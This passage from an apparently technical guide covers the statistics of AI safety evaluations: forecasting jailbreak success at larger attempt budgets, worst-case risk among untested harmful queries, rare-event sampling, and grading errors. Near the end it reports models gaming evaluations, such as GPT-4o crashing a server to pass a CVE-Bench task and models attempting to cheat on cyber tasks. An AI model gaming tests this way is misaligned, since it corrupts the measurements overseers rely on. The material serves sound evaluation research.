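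The average error depended on the number of queries as well as the number of attempts. Cutting the queries from 159 to 40 raised it from 1.7 to 2.9 points. With about 800 attempts in total, ten attempts at each of 80 queries did better than 20 at each of 40 or five at each of 159. This split can be recommended only if the beta model is right, because adding queries makes the estimate of α more precise without testing the assumed shape of the distribution.

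### What SABER's interval leaves out

Feng and colleagues compute an interval by taking α plus or minus 1.96 standard errors and putting both ends into the anchored formula. Suppose ASR@100 is 60%, α is 0.4 and its standard error is 0.05. The forecast for ASR@1000 is

1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4 = 84%.

The ends for α are 0.302 and 0.498, which give an interval from 80% to 87%.

This calculation treats ASR@100 as known exactly. If the 60% comes from 100 queries, its standard error for new queries of the same kind is 4.9 points. The formula multiplies that error by 0.1^0.4 (0.40), so the error in ASR@100 contributes 1.9 points to the forecast's standard error. The error in α contributes 1.8 points, so the interval, which includes only the error in α, leaves out about half of the sampling variance. For a claim about only the tested queries, the standard error of ASR@100 is about 3 points, which is smaller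 but still not negligible.

The two errors also tend to have the same sign. A sample with unusually many resistant queries lowers both ASR@100 and the fitted α, and each change lowers the forecast.

| Uncertainty included | 95% interval for ASR@1000 |
|---|---|
| α only | 80% to 87% |
| α and ASR@100, with unrelated errors | 78% to 89% |
| α and ASR@100, with fully aligned errors | 75% to 90% |
| No model for the spread of p | 50% to 99.999% |

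The gap between the last two rows shows how much of the precision comes from the beta assumption. Feng and colleagues tested that assumption on their 12 combinations, and the beta distribution fitted adequately in nine, was marginal in one and failed in two. The marginal case produced the largest forecasting error, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Their formulas give an interval of about 79% to 85% with the fitted parameters for that case, and adding the error in ASR@100 would not extend it to 88.6%. In the case with the second-largest error, 3.2 points, the true rate also falls outside the SABER interval, even though the beta distribution passed the test.

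Turning the forecast around makes the uncertainty more obvious. Feng and colleagues also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. In the example above, reaching 95% would take about 18,000 attempts, but the interval for α alone allows anything from 6,500 to 98,000. (One passage in their paper says that a small α means a small required budget. Their formula implies the opposite for a given ASR@n.)

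### Resampling tasks through the whole fit

A bootstrap over tasks accounts for both sources of sampling error and the relationship between them. The bootstrap takes four steps when the forecast is about new tasks of the same kind.

1. Draw T tasks with replacement from the T tested, keeping all of each task's attempts together.
2. Recompute ASR@n or pass@n, and refit α and β from the beginning.
3. Put the new values into the forecasting formula.
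4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the forecasts.

If the evaluator chose among several models after looking at the data, step 2 has to repeat that choice as well. Holding α at its original value while resampling ASR@n would leave out the variance that comes from estimating α.

As with direct estimates, the bootstrap is unreliable when the result depends on two or three tasks with a single success each, and it fails when no attempt succeeded. The exact bound from pooled failures still applies when k is larger than n. If 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks all fail, the upper bound on average pass@1000 is 26%.

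Resampling doesn't correct a wrong model. If the true distribution of p has a cluster of very hard tasks that a beta distribution can't represent, every refit has the same error, and the interval may be narrow and still miss the true value.

### Tasks the model can never solve

A beta distribution has no lump of probability at exactly zero, so it implies that every task will eventually be solved. Some tasks may be truly impossible, for example because a filter blocks every answer to a harmful request. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of impossible tasks, and the beta-binomial forecast becomes

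pass@k = (1 − π) × (1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)).

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed this addition when applying SABER's model to another kind of attack, because a single beta distribution could not represent the results. The attack succeeded on nearly every attempt for some behaviors, rarely for others, and never in 100 attempts for many.

The anchored forecast can include the same share:

ASR@k = 1 − π − (1 − ASR@n − π) × (n/k)^α.

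For an ASR@100 of 60%, the forecasts for k = 1,000 are as follows.

| Share impossible (π) | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 10% | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| 20% | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The evaluator has to refit α for each π, and α usually rises because the beta part no longer has to cover the impossible tasks. The evaluator can rarely tell from the data which row is right. In the programming-contest data that Singh and Singh analyzed, 87 of 140 tasks had no success even in 10,000 attempts. The estimated failure rate at k = 1,000 is 71% if those tasks are treated as impossible and 68% if each is given a small chance of success.

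Giving hard tasks extra attempts can make the forecast more accurate. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half the tasks had p = 0.3 and half were impossible, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. When every task got the same number of attempts, the ordinary beta-binomial forecast was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks corrected it much faster. The paper's proof that the fit converges does not cover this case, because it requires every p to be above zero.

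The choice of π should depend on the claim. An evaluator arguing that a model is safe needs an upper limit, and should assume that no tasks are impossible unless there is evidence of an obstacle that more attempts can't overcome. An evaluator arguing that the model has a capability needs a lower limit. The safest one is pass@n itself, with its sampling error, because more attempts can't lower the chance of success.

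### Checking a forecast on held-back attempts

An evaluator can test a forecasting method on the existing log before relying on it. With 100 attempts per task, the evaluator draws ten from each task at random, forecasts pass@100 from them, and compares the forecast with the direct estimate from all 100. The test covers the same tenfold increase as a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000. Repeating it with different draws shows whether the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, but the repeats use the same tasks, so they provide little evidence about coverage for new ones.

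A method that fails this check should not be used for the longer forecast. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work, because the gain from 10 to 100 attempts depends mainly on tasks with p between 0.01 and 0.1, while the gain from 100 to 1,000 depends on tasks where p is about ten times lower. Even a forecast that works for these tasks may not hold for the much larger number of different queries that users send after release.

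A better check is to run new attempts where the forecast is most uncertain. In the example with 100 tasks and 40 unsolved, the forecast of 84% implies that another 1,000 attempts at each unsolved task would solve about 60% of those tasks. The evaluator can run these attempts on 20 of the 40, chosen at random, which takes 20,000 attempts, compared with 100,000 to run 1,000 at every task. If the forecast is right, about 12 of the 20 should be solved, and there is only about a 2% chance that seven or fewer will be.

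The same attempts also give an estimate that does not depend on the beta model. If the AI model solves 12 of the 20 tasks, the exact 95% interval for the share of unsolved tasks that it could solve this way is 36% to 81%. Adding the 60 tasks already solved gives a total of 74% to 92% of the 100 tasks. This interval is only slightly wider than the widest model-based interval in the earlier table, though it covers only the tested tasks. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, ranges that hold without a statistical model, and model-based forecasts separately, so that readers can tell which part of a result comes from the attempts and which from the assumed distribution.

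## Forecasting the worst case among many more queries

The previous section's beta-binomial forecasts covered more attempts at tasks the evaluator had already tested. After release, a model also receives queries that nobody tested, and a few of them may be far more dangerous than any in the test set. Sampling one response per test query gives little warning of such queries. If a model answers 1,000 random queries once each without harm, the exact bound for an all-fail record still allows a harm rate high enough to make at least one harmful answer to the next 100,000 queries nearly certain.

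*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring its success probability p, the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior being tested for. The paper calls this the elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has p = 0.001, but a single response would almost always make it look safe.

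Suppose an evaluator tests T queries and wants to forecast what will happen over N deployment queries drawn independently from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the N queries.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

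Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 100,000 queries each have p = 0.00001, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### How maxima behave

Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes averages. Let S(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds x. The highest of N independent draws is at most x with probability (1 − S(x))^N, so the distribution of this maximum depends on how fast S falls in the tail.

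Suppose S falls exponentially, with S(x) = e^(−x/β). At x = β(log N + g), S equals e^(−g)/N, and the chance that the maximum lies below this point is

(1 − e^(−g)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−g)) as N grows.

This limit is the Gumbel distribution. The typical maximum rises by 2.3β each time N grows tenfold. Its standard deviation stays at about 1.28β as N grows, whereas the standard deviation of an average shrinks.

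If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution is one of three types. Exponential tails lead to the Gumbel type, as do many other tails, including those of the normal distribution. Heavier tails that follow a power law lead to the Fréchet type. Many distributions with a fixed upper limit lead to the Weibull type, including the uniform scores used earlier to show how the bootstrap fails.

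### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score is −2.6 for p = 0.000001, −1.5 for p = 0.01 and 0.4 for p = 0.5. It has no upper limit, so a forecast made on this scale never turns into a probability above 1. The forecast assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, so log S(ψ) is close to a straight line, aψ + b, for large ψ, with a negative slope a = −1/β. The forecast takes five steps.

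1. Estimate p for each of the T test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Sort the scores. About i/T of all queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest.
3. Fit a line by least squares to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of these shares on the vertical axis.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where the score is ψ = −(log N + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with −b, which does not follow from its own line.)
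5. Convert back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at p = 10^(−6) and the one-in-1,000 query at p = 10^(−4). Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by two thirds, so the one-in-10,000 query should have p = 0.2% and the one-in-100,000 query p = 1.7%, which is the forecast for N = 100,000. As in the straight-line fit for repeated attempts, −log p follows a power law, but in the number of queries rather than attempts.

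The argument for expecting a Gumbel tail is a loose analogy. Jones and colleagues compare drawing more queries to giving a model more training, which lowers its loss along a power law. The main support for the method is therefore how accurately it predicts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for harmful chemical and biological information on 19 topics. For each topic, a version of Claude fine-tuned to comply with any request wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model.

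They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The log error in the table is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Underestimates of worst-query risk | 34% | 72% |
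| Mean log error, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean log error, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method clearly did better, but its mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the mean log error, from 2.0 for 100 queries to 1.3 for 1,000. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of 100 queries but the top 1% of 1,000, so the larger set provides better information about the tail.

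Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so underestimating 34% of the time suggests a modest upward bias. The bias is probably larger, because a perfect line would underestimate the maximum more than half the time. The forecast is the level that one query in N exceeds, and the highest of N queries exceeds that level 63% of the time. Replacing N with 1.44N in step 4 would forecast the median maximum instead.

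In a smaller experiment that came closer to what evaluators care about, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful harmful information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had a mean log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. But the probabilities here were much higher, which left less room for large log errors. In another test, on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, the mean log error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

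None of these forecasts came with an interval. The authors list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

### Why the regression's own standard error is too small

As in the straight-line fit for repeated attempts, the points are neither independent nor equally precise. With an exponential tail, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores averages β, the next gap β/2, the next β/3, and so on. Each score is the tenth-highest score plus the gaps in between, so an unusually wide gap near the bottom raises every score above it.

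Economists encountered this problem when fitting lines to the logarithms of city sizes and their ranks. In *Rank-1/2*, Gabaix and Ibragimov (2011) show that the standard error of the slope is approximately √(2/j) times the slope, where j is the number of points, and recommend subtracting ½ from each rank to reduce bias. The result also applies to elicitation scores, because city sizes roughly follow a Pareto distribution and the logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential tail.

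For ten scores, the correct standard error is 45% of the slope. If the line explains 90% of the variation in the ten points, the usual formula gives 12%.

A simpler estimate of β is the average amount by which the top j − 1 scores exceed the j-th highest. Its standard error is β/√(j − 1), or 33% of β when j = 10. Santos and Cajueiro (2024), in *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents*, confirm that this estimate is more precise than the regression when the tail is exactly exponential. But it gives more weight to the lowest of the chosen scores, so its error increases more if those scores lie outside the tail. Santos and Cajueiro recommend computing both estimates. They also show that the uncorrected regression overestimates β in small samples, which may explain part of the upward bias in the Gumbel-tail forecasts.

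### A prediction interval for the future maximum

A confidence interval for the line would still be too narrow, because the future maximum is random. Even if the evaluator knew the tail exactly, two deployments of 100,000 queries from the same distribution would have different worst queries. A prediction interval has to account for this randomness as well as the error in the fit.

If the tail above the j-th highest test score, u, is exponential, the evaluator can build such an interval by simulation.

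1. Estimate β as the average excess of the top j − 1 scores over u.
2. Draw g₁ from a gamma distribution with shape j, g₂ from one with shape j − 1, and e from an exponential distribution, the last two independently of the first and all with scale 1.
3. Compute u + β × log(N g₁ / (T e)) × (j − 1)/g₂.
4. Repeat at least 10,000 times, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and convert them to probabilities.

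The draw g₁ represents uncertainty about how many queries score above u, g₂ represents the error in β, and e represents random variation in the deployment sample. The next table applies this to the earlier example, with 1,000 test queries, a forecast of 1.7% and the same fitted line throughout.

| Uncertainty included | 95% interval for worst-query risk, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Slope only, with the usual regression error of 12% | 0.7% to 5% |
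| Luck of the deployment sample only | 0.6% to 12% |
| Luck and estimation error, top 10 scores | 0.09% to 52% |
| Luck and estimation error, top 50 scores | 0.2% to 19% |

Reporting only the first row would greatly overstate the precision of the forecast. With ten scores, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 37%, so an evaluator could not use this test to claim that none of the 100,000 queries will work more than 10% of the time.

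### How many top scores to use

Using 50 scores instead of ten narrows the interval a lot, but only if the top 50 follow the same line as the top ten. Lower scores may come from ordinary queries that have little to do with the tail. The evaluator should estimate β from, say, the top 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 scores and plot the results. If the estimates stay roughly level over a range, any number of scores in that range is reasonable. If they drift steadily, the test set has probably not reached the region where the line holds. Either way, the report should show the interval at several values of j, since choosing the one that gives the lowest risk would bias the result.

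The Gumbel assumption matters even more than the choice of j. A more general model adds a shape parameter, which is zero for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. With ten scores, the estimate of this parameter has a standard error of about 0.3. In the example, changing the parameter from 0 to −0.3 lowers the forecast from 1.7% to 0.03%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the forecast to 79%. Ten scores are too few to distinguish between these cases, so even the interval from 0.09% to 52% depends on a barely tested assumption.

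### Estimating very small elicitation probabilities

The method also needs accurate values of p for the most dangerous queries. With 100 responses per query, a query with p well below 0.01 will usually produce no harmful responses, which leaves its score undefined. Selecting the highest estimates adds the same bias as selecting the best of several setups. If 1,000 queries all had p = 0.01, the highest observed rate would usually be 5% or 6%, and the fitted tail would reflect only sampling noise.

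Importance sampling can reduce the number of responses needed to estimate p. The evaluator samples from an altered model that produces harmful responses more often, then weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a certain response, that response counts for 1/100. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can.

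Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created the altered model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusal. They matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities around 10^(−4) from 500 responses. At that probability, 500 direct samples would include no harmful response about 95% of the time. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query and left out queries for which those samples included no harmful response, so the test provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities.

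Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as 10^(−9) by training the model's weights to make the rare event more likely. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment, because they could calculate the true probability of such events separately. For those rarer than 10^(−7), the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. But on the smaller of their two models, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude with 128 samples per estimate.

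Importance sampling can fail without visible signs. If the altered model almost never produces one important kind of harmful response, the sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low. The weights of the responses in the sample can still look stable, so the calculated standard error will be too small. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot show that the altered model covers every way the event can happen.

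In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They pause the model partway through its responses, group similar partial responses, and generate more continuations for groups that contain few of them, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. In three categories of harmful request to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues, but these averages came from only five runs. For a story-writing event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10^(−5), the average over 40 runs was within 5%, but the standard deviation across single runs was larger than the probability itself. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole estimate several times and account for the spread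 in the forecast.

Which estimator is best also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on small models and found that the ranking could reverse when they penalized underestimates more heavily. They suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risk. Such a method still can't replace an upper bound, because its random error may be larger than its upward bias.

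Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below τ, the chance that at least one of N new queries has p above τ is 1 − F(τ)^N. They tested this on 7,725 rewrites of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% to predict the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was an easy test, since rewrites of the same request almost certainly fell on both sides of the split. Like the bootstrap, the formula also gives zero probability to any query worse than the worst one tested. Angell and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the Gumbel-tail method, which can extrapolate beyond that point.

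### When deployment queries differ from test queries

All these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. They propose building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but users may start asking for different things as models improve. If ordinary users and attackers send very different queries, the evaluator should forecast each group separately, using the number of queries expected from each. A random sample of all traffic might contain hardly any attacks.

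Adaptive attackers are a harder problem because they learn from each refusal. Even simple rewording can have a large effect. In a test by Angell and colleagues on 100 harmful requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests. This rose to 61% with the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewrites of each request. An attacker who searches for such wordings may need only a few hundred queries to get a result that would take many thousands of random draws. Increasing N gives a rough check. If each adaptive query counts as 100 random ones, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the example rises from 1.7% to 16%. Increasing N does not help if attackers find a kind of query that the test distribution could never produce.

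The dangerous tail may also be missing from the test set by chance. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time, while all other queries follow the line in the example. A test of 1,000 queries would include no such query 90% of the time, and the top ten scores would then not reveal the trick. Among 100,000 deployment queries, about ten would use it. If none of the 1,000 test queries exceeds a danger threshold, an evaluator who assumes no shape for the tail can conclude only that, with 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of all queries do, or about 300 in 100,000.

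Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This would shorten the extrapolation and could reveal a change in the distribution, although the forecast could not account for a new trick until it appeared in the monitored sample.

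## Dependent attempts, early stopping and grading errors

The methods so far assume that attempts at a task are independent, that their number does not depend on the results, and that every recorded success is real. These assumptions are often false in practice, and the resulting error can be much larger than the width of the interval. The log usually contains signs of the problem if the evaluator recorded every attempt.

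### Attempts that share their luck

Attempts are not independent if something affects several of them at once. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted memory as causes, and advises starting every attempt in a clean environment. Shared state can also help a model. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier attempts.

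Suppose an evaluator runs attempts in batches of ten, with one server per batch. A tool is broken on half the servers, so the model never succeeds there. On the other servers, each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success. The overall success rate is 0.1, so the usual formula gives a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But the true chance that a batch contains a success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%.

The 65% estimate is too high for an attacker whose ten attempts also share one server. But if only the evaluator's servers have the fault, the attacker's p is 0.2 and the relevant pass@10 is 89%. Sharing a server also makes failures weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. A hundred attempts on one server would all fail half the time, whereas a hundred independent attempts with p = 0.1 would all fail in about one in 38,000 evaluations.

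*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to give more varied answers, suggests a rough correction. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, the effective number of attempts is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In the example ρ is 1/9, so ten attempts count as five independent ones, which would include at least one success 41% of the time, close to the true 45%. A hundred attempts on one server count as 8.3, which gives 58%, but the true figure is 50%. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is only a guide for a maximum, and evaluators should not use its result in an exact bound.

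Counting test cases as attempts, a misuse described in *Beyond Pass@k*, is an extreme case of dependence. On a synthetic benchmark, the paper reports scores of 0.96 to 0.98 when each test case counts as an attempt, and 0.00 to 0.12 when only complete runs count.

### Checking for differences between batches

An evaluator who records the server, random seed, tester and start time of each attempt can compare success counts across batches. Suppose ten batches of ten attempts at one task contain 0, 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 4 and 0 successes. If the ten successes fell at random among the hundred attempts, the counts would be this uneven only about 1% of the time. The variance of the counts is 2.5 times what the binomial distribution predicts, so the hundred attempts estimate the success rate about as precisely as 40 independent attempts would.

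The comparison has to be made within each task, because differences in difficulty between tasks can look like dependence between attempts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) predicted the share of programming problems that a model solves in all five runs. When it assumed the same success rate for every problem, the prediction was wrong by about 34 percentage points.

Variation between complete runs of a benchmark is not enough to show that attempts within a run share luck. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between single-run scores, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. But independent attempts at the benchmark's 500 tasks could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points.

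Comparing batches cannot reveal a factor that they all share. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An evaluator who used only one of those setups could not detect this effect from the log. If every attempt fails, the log also gives no information about dependence, because every batch looks the same.

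A safer approach is to treat each batch as one observation. In the log above, four of ten batches contain a success, so the estimated chance of a success in ten attempts is 40%, with an exact interval from 12% to 74%. This requires independence between batches but not within them. If all ten batches had failed, the 95% upper bound would be 26%, the same bound that the earlier formula gives for pass@10 after a hundred independent failures. However, the evaluator would lose the 3% bound on a single attempt, which does depend on independence within batches.

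### Attempts that build on earlier ones

Learning between attempts has the opposite effect, making the formula's estimate too low. Suppose an agent keeps notes, so that its chance of success is 2% on the first attempt and rises by two percentage points after each failure, reaching 20% on the tenth. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would find p = 0.02 and calculate a pass@10 of 18%, but the true chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 69%. The same problem arises when a human tester learns how to get past a model's safeguards.

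Learning appears in the log as a success rate that rises with the attempt number. This rise can disappear if testers stop at the first success, because easy tasks then drop out early and later attempts are mostly on hard tasks.

Evaluators can prevent an agent from learning across attempts by resetting the environment and the agent's history each time and carrying over no feedback. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, uses this protocol. It allows a retry to replace an attempt only if the infrastructure failed, and the retry stays in the record. Refusals, mistakes and exhausted budgets count as failures.

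But real attackers learn from earlier attempts, so a reset can remove the learning that the evaluator needs to measure. The evaluator can instead treat the whole campaign as the unit, as Kaur does when an expert adapts a hundred prompts in sequence. For example, the evaluator might run 20 campaigns of up to ten attempts each, wiping the agent's memory only between campaigns. If 14 campaigns succeed, the estimated chance that a campaign succeeds is 70%, with an exact interval from 46% to 88%. This design requires many attempts for few observations, since up to 200 attempts yield only 20. Human testers also cannot forget what they learned, so each campaign needs a new person.

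### Logs that end at the first success

Teams often stop testing a task once the model solves it, because more attempts cannot change the result. If every task had the same cap on attempts, teams can still use the log to calculate the share of tasks solved by attempt j, for any j up to the cap. This share is an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within j attempts, even if attempts build on each other. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal requests, plots this share as a "discovery function" against the number of attack strategies tried.

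When testing stops at the first success, the log doesn't show how many successes each task would have had with further attempts. Dividing the one success by the number of attempts made gives a badly biased estimate of the success probability p. If p is 0.1 and the tester continues until the first success, this ratio averages 0.26. Stopping at a success also invalidates the unbiased estimator of pass@k and the usual Clopper–Pearson interval, as does extra sampling of hard tasks.

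An exact interval is still possible for one task with independent attempts. If testing stops at the first success, and that success comes on attempt 20, the lower limit for p solves 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025 and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^19 = 0.025. The interval is 0.1% to 18% for p and 1% to 86% for pass@10. With one success in a fixed 20 attempts, the interval for pass@10 was 1% to 94%. The upper limits differ because the stopping rule changes which other results were possible.

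When tasks have different attempt caps, evaluators need a survival curve, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose 20 tasks have a cap of 10 attempts and another 20 have a cap of 50. The model solves eight tasks in each group within 10 attempts, then solves six of the remaining 12 in the higher-cap group by attempt 50. Counting 22 of 40 tasks as solved gives 55%, which is too low an estimate of the success rate at 50 attempts because the 12 unsolved tasks in the lower-cap group never received attempts 11 to 50.

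The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies the shares of tasks that stay unsolved at each stage, counting only tasks still being tested. Here the product is 24/40 × 6/12 = 30%, so the estimated share solved within 50 attempts is 70%. Greenwood's formula, which is standard for this estimator, gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points and an interval from 51% to 89%.

This assumes that the caps had nothing to do with difficulty. If the team gave up early on tasks that looked hopeless, 70% is too high. Without that assumption, the data show only that the model would have solved between 55% and 85% of these 40 tasks, depending on how many of the 12 tasks stopped at ten attempts it would have solved with more.

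### Stopping when the interval looks good

A team may instead watch the interval and stop once it is narrow enough or supports the claim they hope to make. The interval then has to be valid at every point where the team might stop, as with sequential tests of absence. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labels, keeps a running measure of the evidence against each candidate value. For 95% confidence, it rejects a candidate when this measure reaches 20, the same cutoff as in the sequential tests.

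A simple version works for the success rate p on one task. The evaluator averages the probability of the whole record over all values of p from 0 to 1, divides that average by the record's probability at one candidate p, and includes the candidate in the interval if the ratio is below 20. For 5 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 0.7% to 16%, compared with 1.6% to 11.3% for an exact interval with a fixed number of attempts. The first interval is wider because it allows the evaluator to stop at any time. Converting both of its limits to pass@k gives an equally valid interval for pass@k.

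Some methods monitor the averages over groups directly, but *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Inference for U-statistics* (Cai, Hu and Li, 2026) covers only groups of two, and its guarantee is for large samples. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses Bayesian intervals, which do not change with the stopping rule, but this does not guarantee their coverage. The paper also warns that stopping decisions can go wrong if the model changes during testing or if earlier results determine which items come next.

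### How the best of many attempts selects grading errors

More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each failed attempt, independently of the others, a model that never succeeds has a 63% chance of at least one recorded success in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

A larger share of recorded successes is false when real successes are rarer. With the same grader and no missed successes, 8% of recorded successes are false when p is 10%, but 91% are false when p is 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, found this pattern in real data. When human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had passed, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. Language models used as judges underestimated this share.

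A task with only one or two passes in hundreds of attempts is therefore suspect. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) recomputes pass@k so that a task counts as solved only after two successes. But if the grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, 100 failed attempts have a 26% chance of producing two or more false successes. The rule would also discard a single real success, which may be the most important result in a dangerous capability evaluation.

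False successes often cluster in particular tasks. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, found several models exploiting the same loopholes in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software flaws. In one task, GPT-4o flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding, without using the intended flaw. Suppose one task in 50 has a loophole that the model uses in half its attempts, and the other tasks have none. The average false-positive rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts only 2% of tasks are falsely solved, rather than 63%. However, the false result on that one task will recur in almost every evaluation.

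The Decoder reports that in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on cyber tasks, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs depending on the model. Most of these attempts do not produce a false success, but how they are graded can change an estimate by more than the sampling error. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, it estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

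### One set of requests under several graders

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of grader affects a best-of-100 result. They sent Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without changing the wording. The table adds an exact 95% interval for new requests of the same kind.

| Grader | What counts as success | Requests with a success | 95% interval |
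|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | No listed refusal phrase | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Trained classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | Specific, convincing answer | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| Informal manual review | Reviewer's judgment | About 42% | 28% to 57% |

The interval for keyword matching lies entirely above the bottom two intervals, so that interval alone doesn't show how large the grading error was. Some responses that avoided refusal phrases were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repetition still had a real effect, because all three automatic graders had recorded no successes for this model with one response per request.

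The manual figure rests on one reviewer's subjective criteria, so it is not a firm reference value. The automatic graders differ in procedure as well as strictness. Keyword matching checked all 100 responses, but the classifier and Qwen3 judged only the response that the trained scorer selected, so both could have missed a harmful answer that the scorer ranked lower. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 grader against independent labels or repeat the whole experiment.

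If testing stops when the grader reports a success, a false success also causes missing data. When a task ends with a false success on attempt 3, attempts 4 to 100 are never run, so a better grader can't examine them. An evaluator who overturns the verdict should resume testing.

### Rechecking successes and failures

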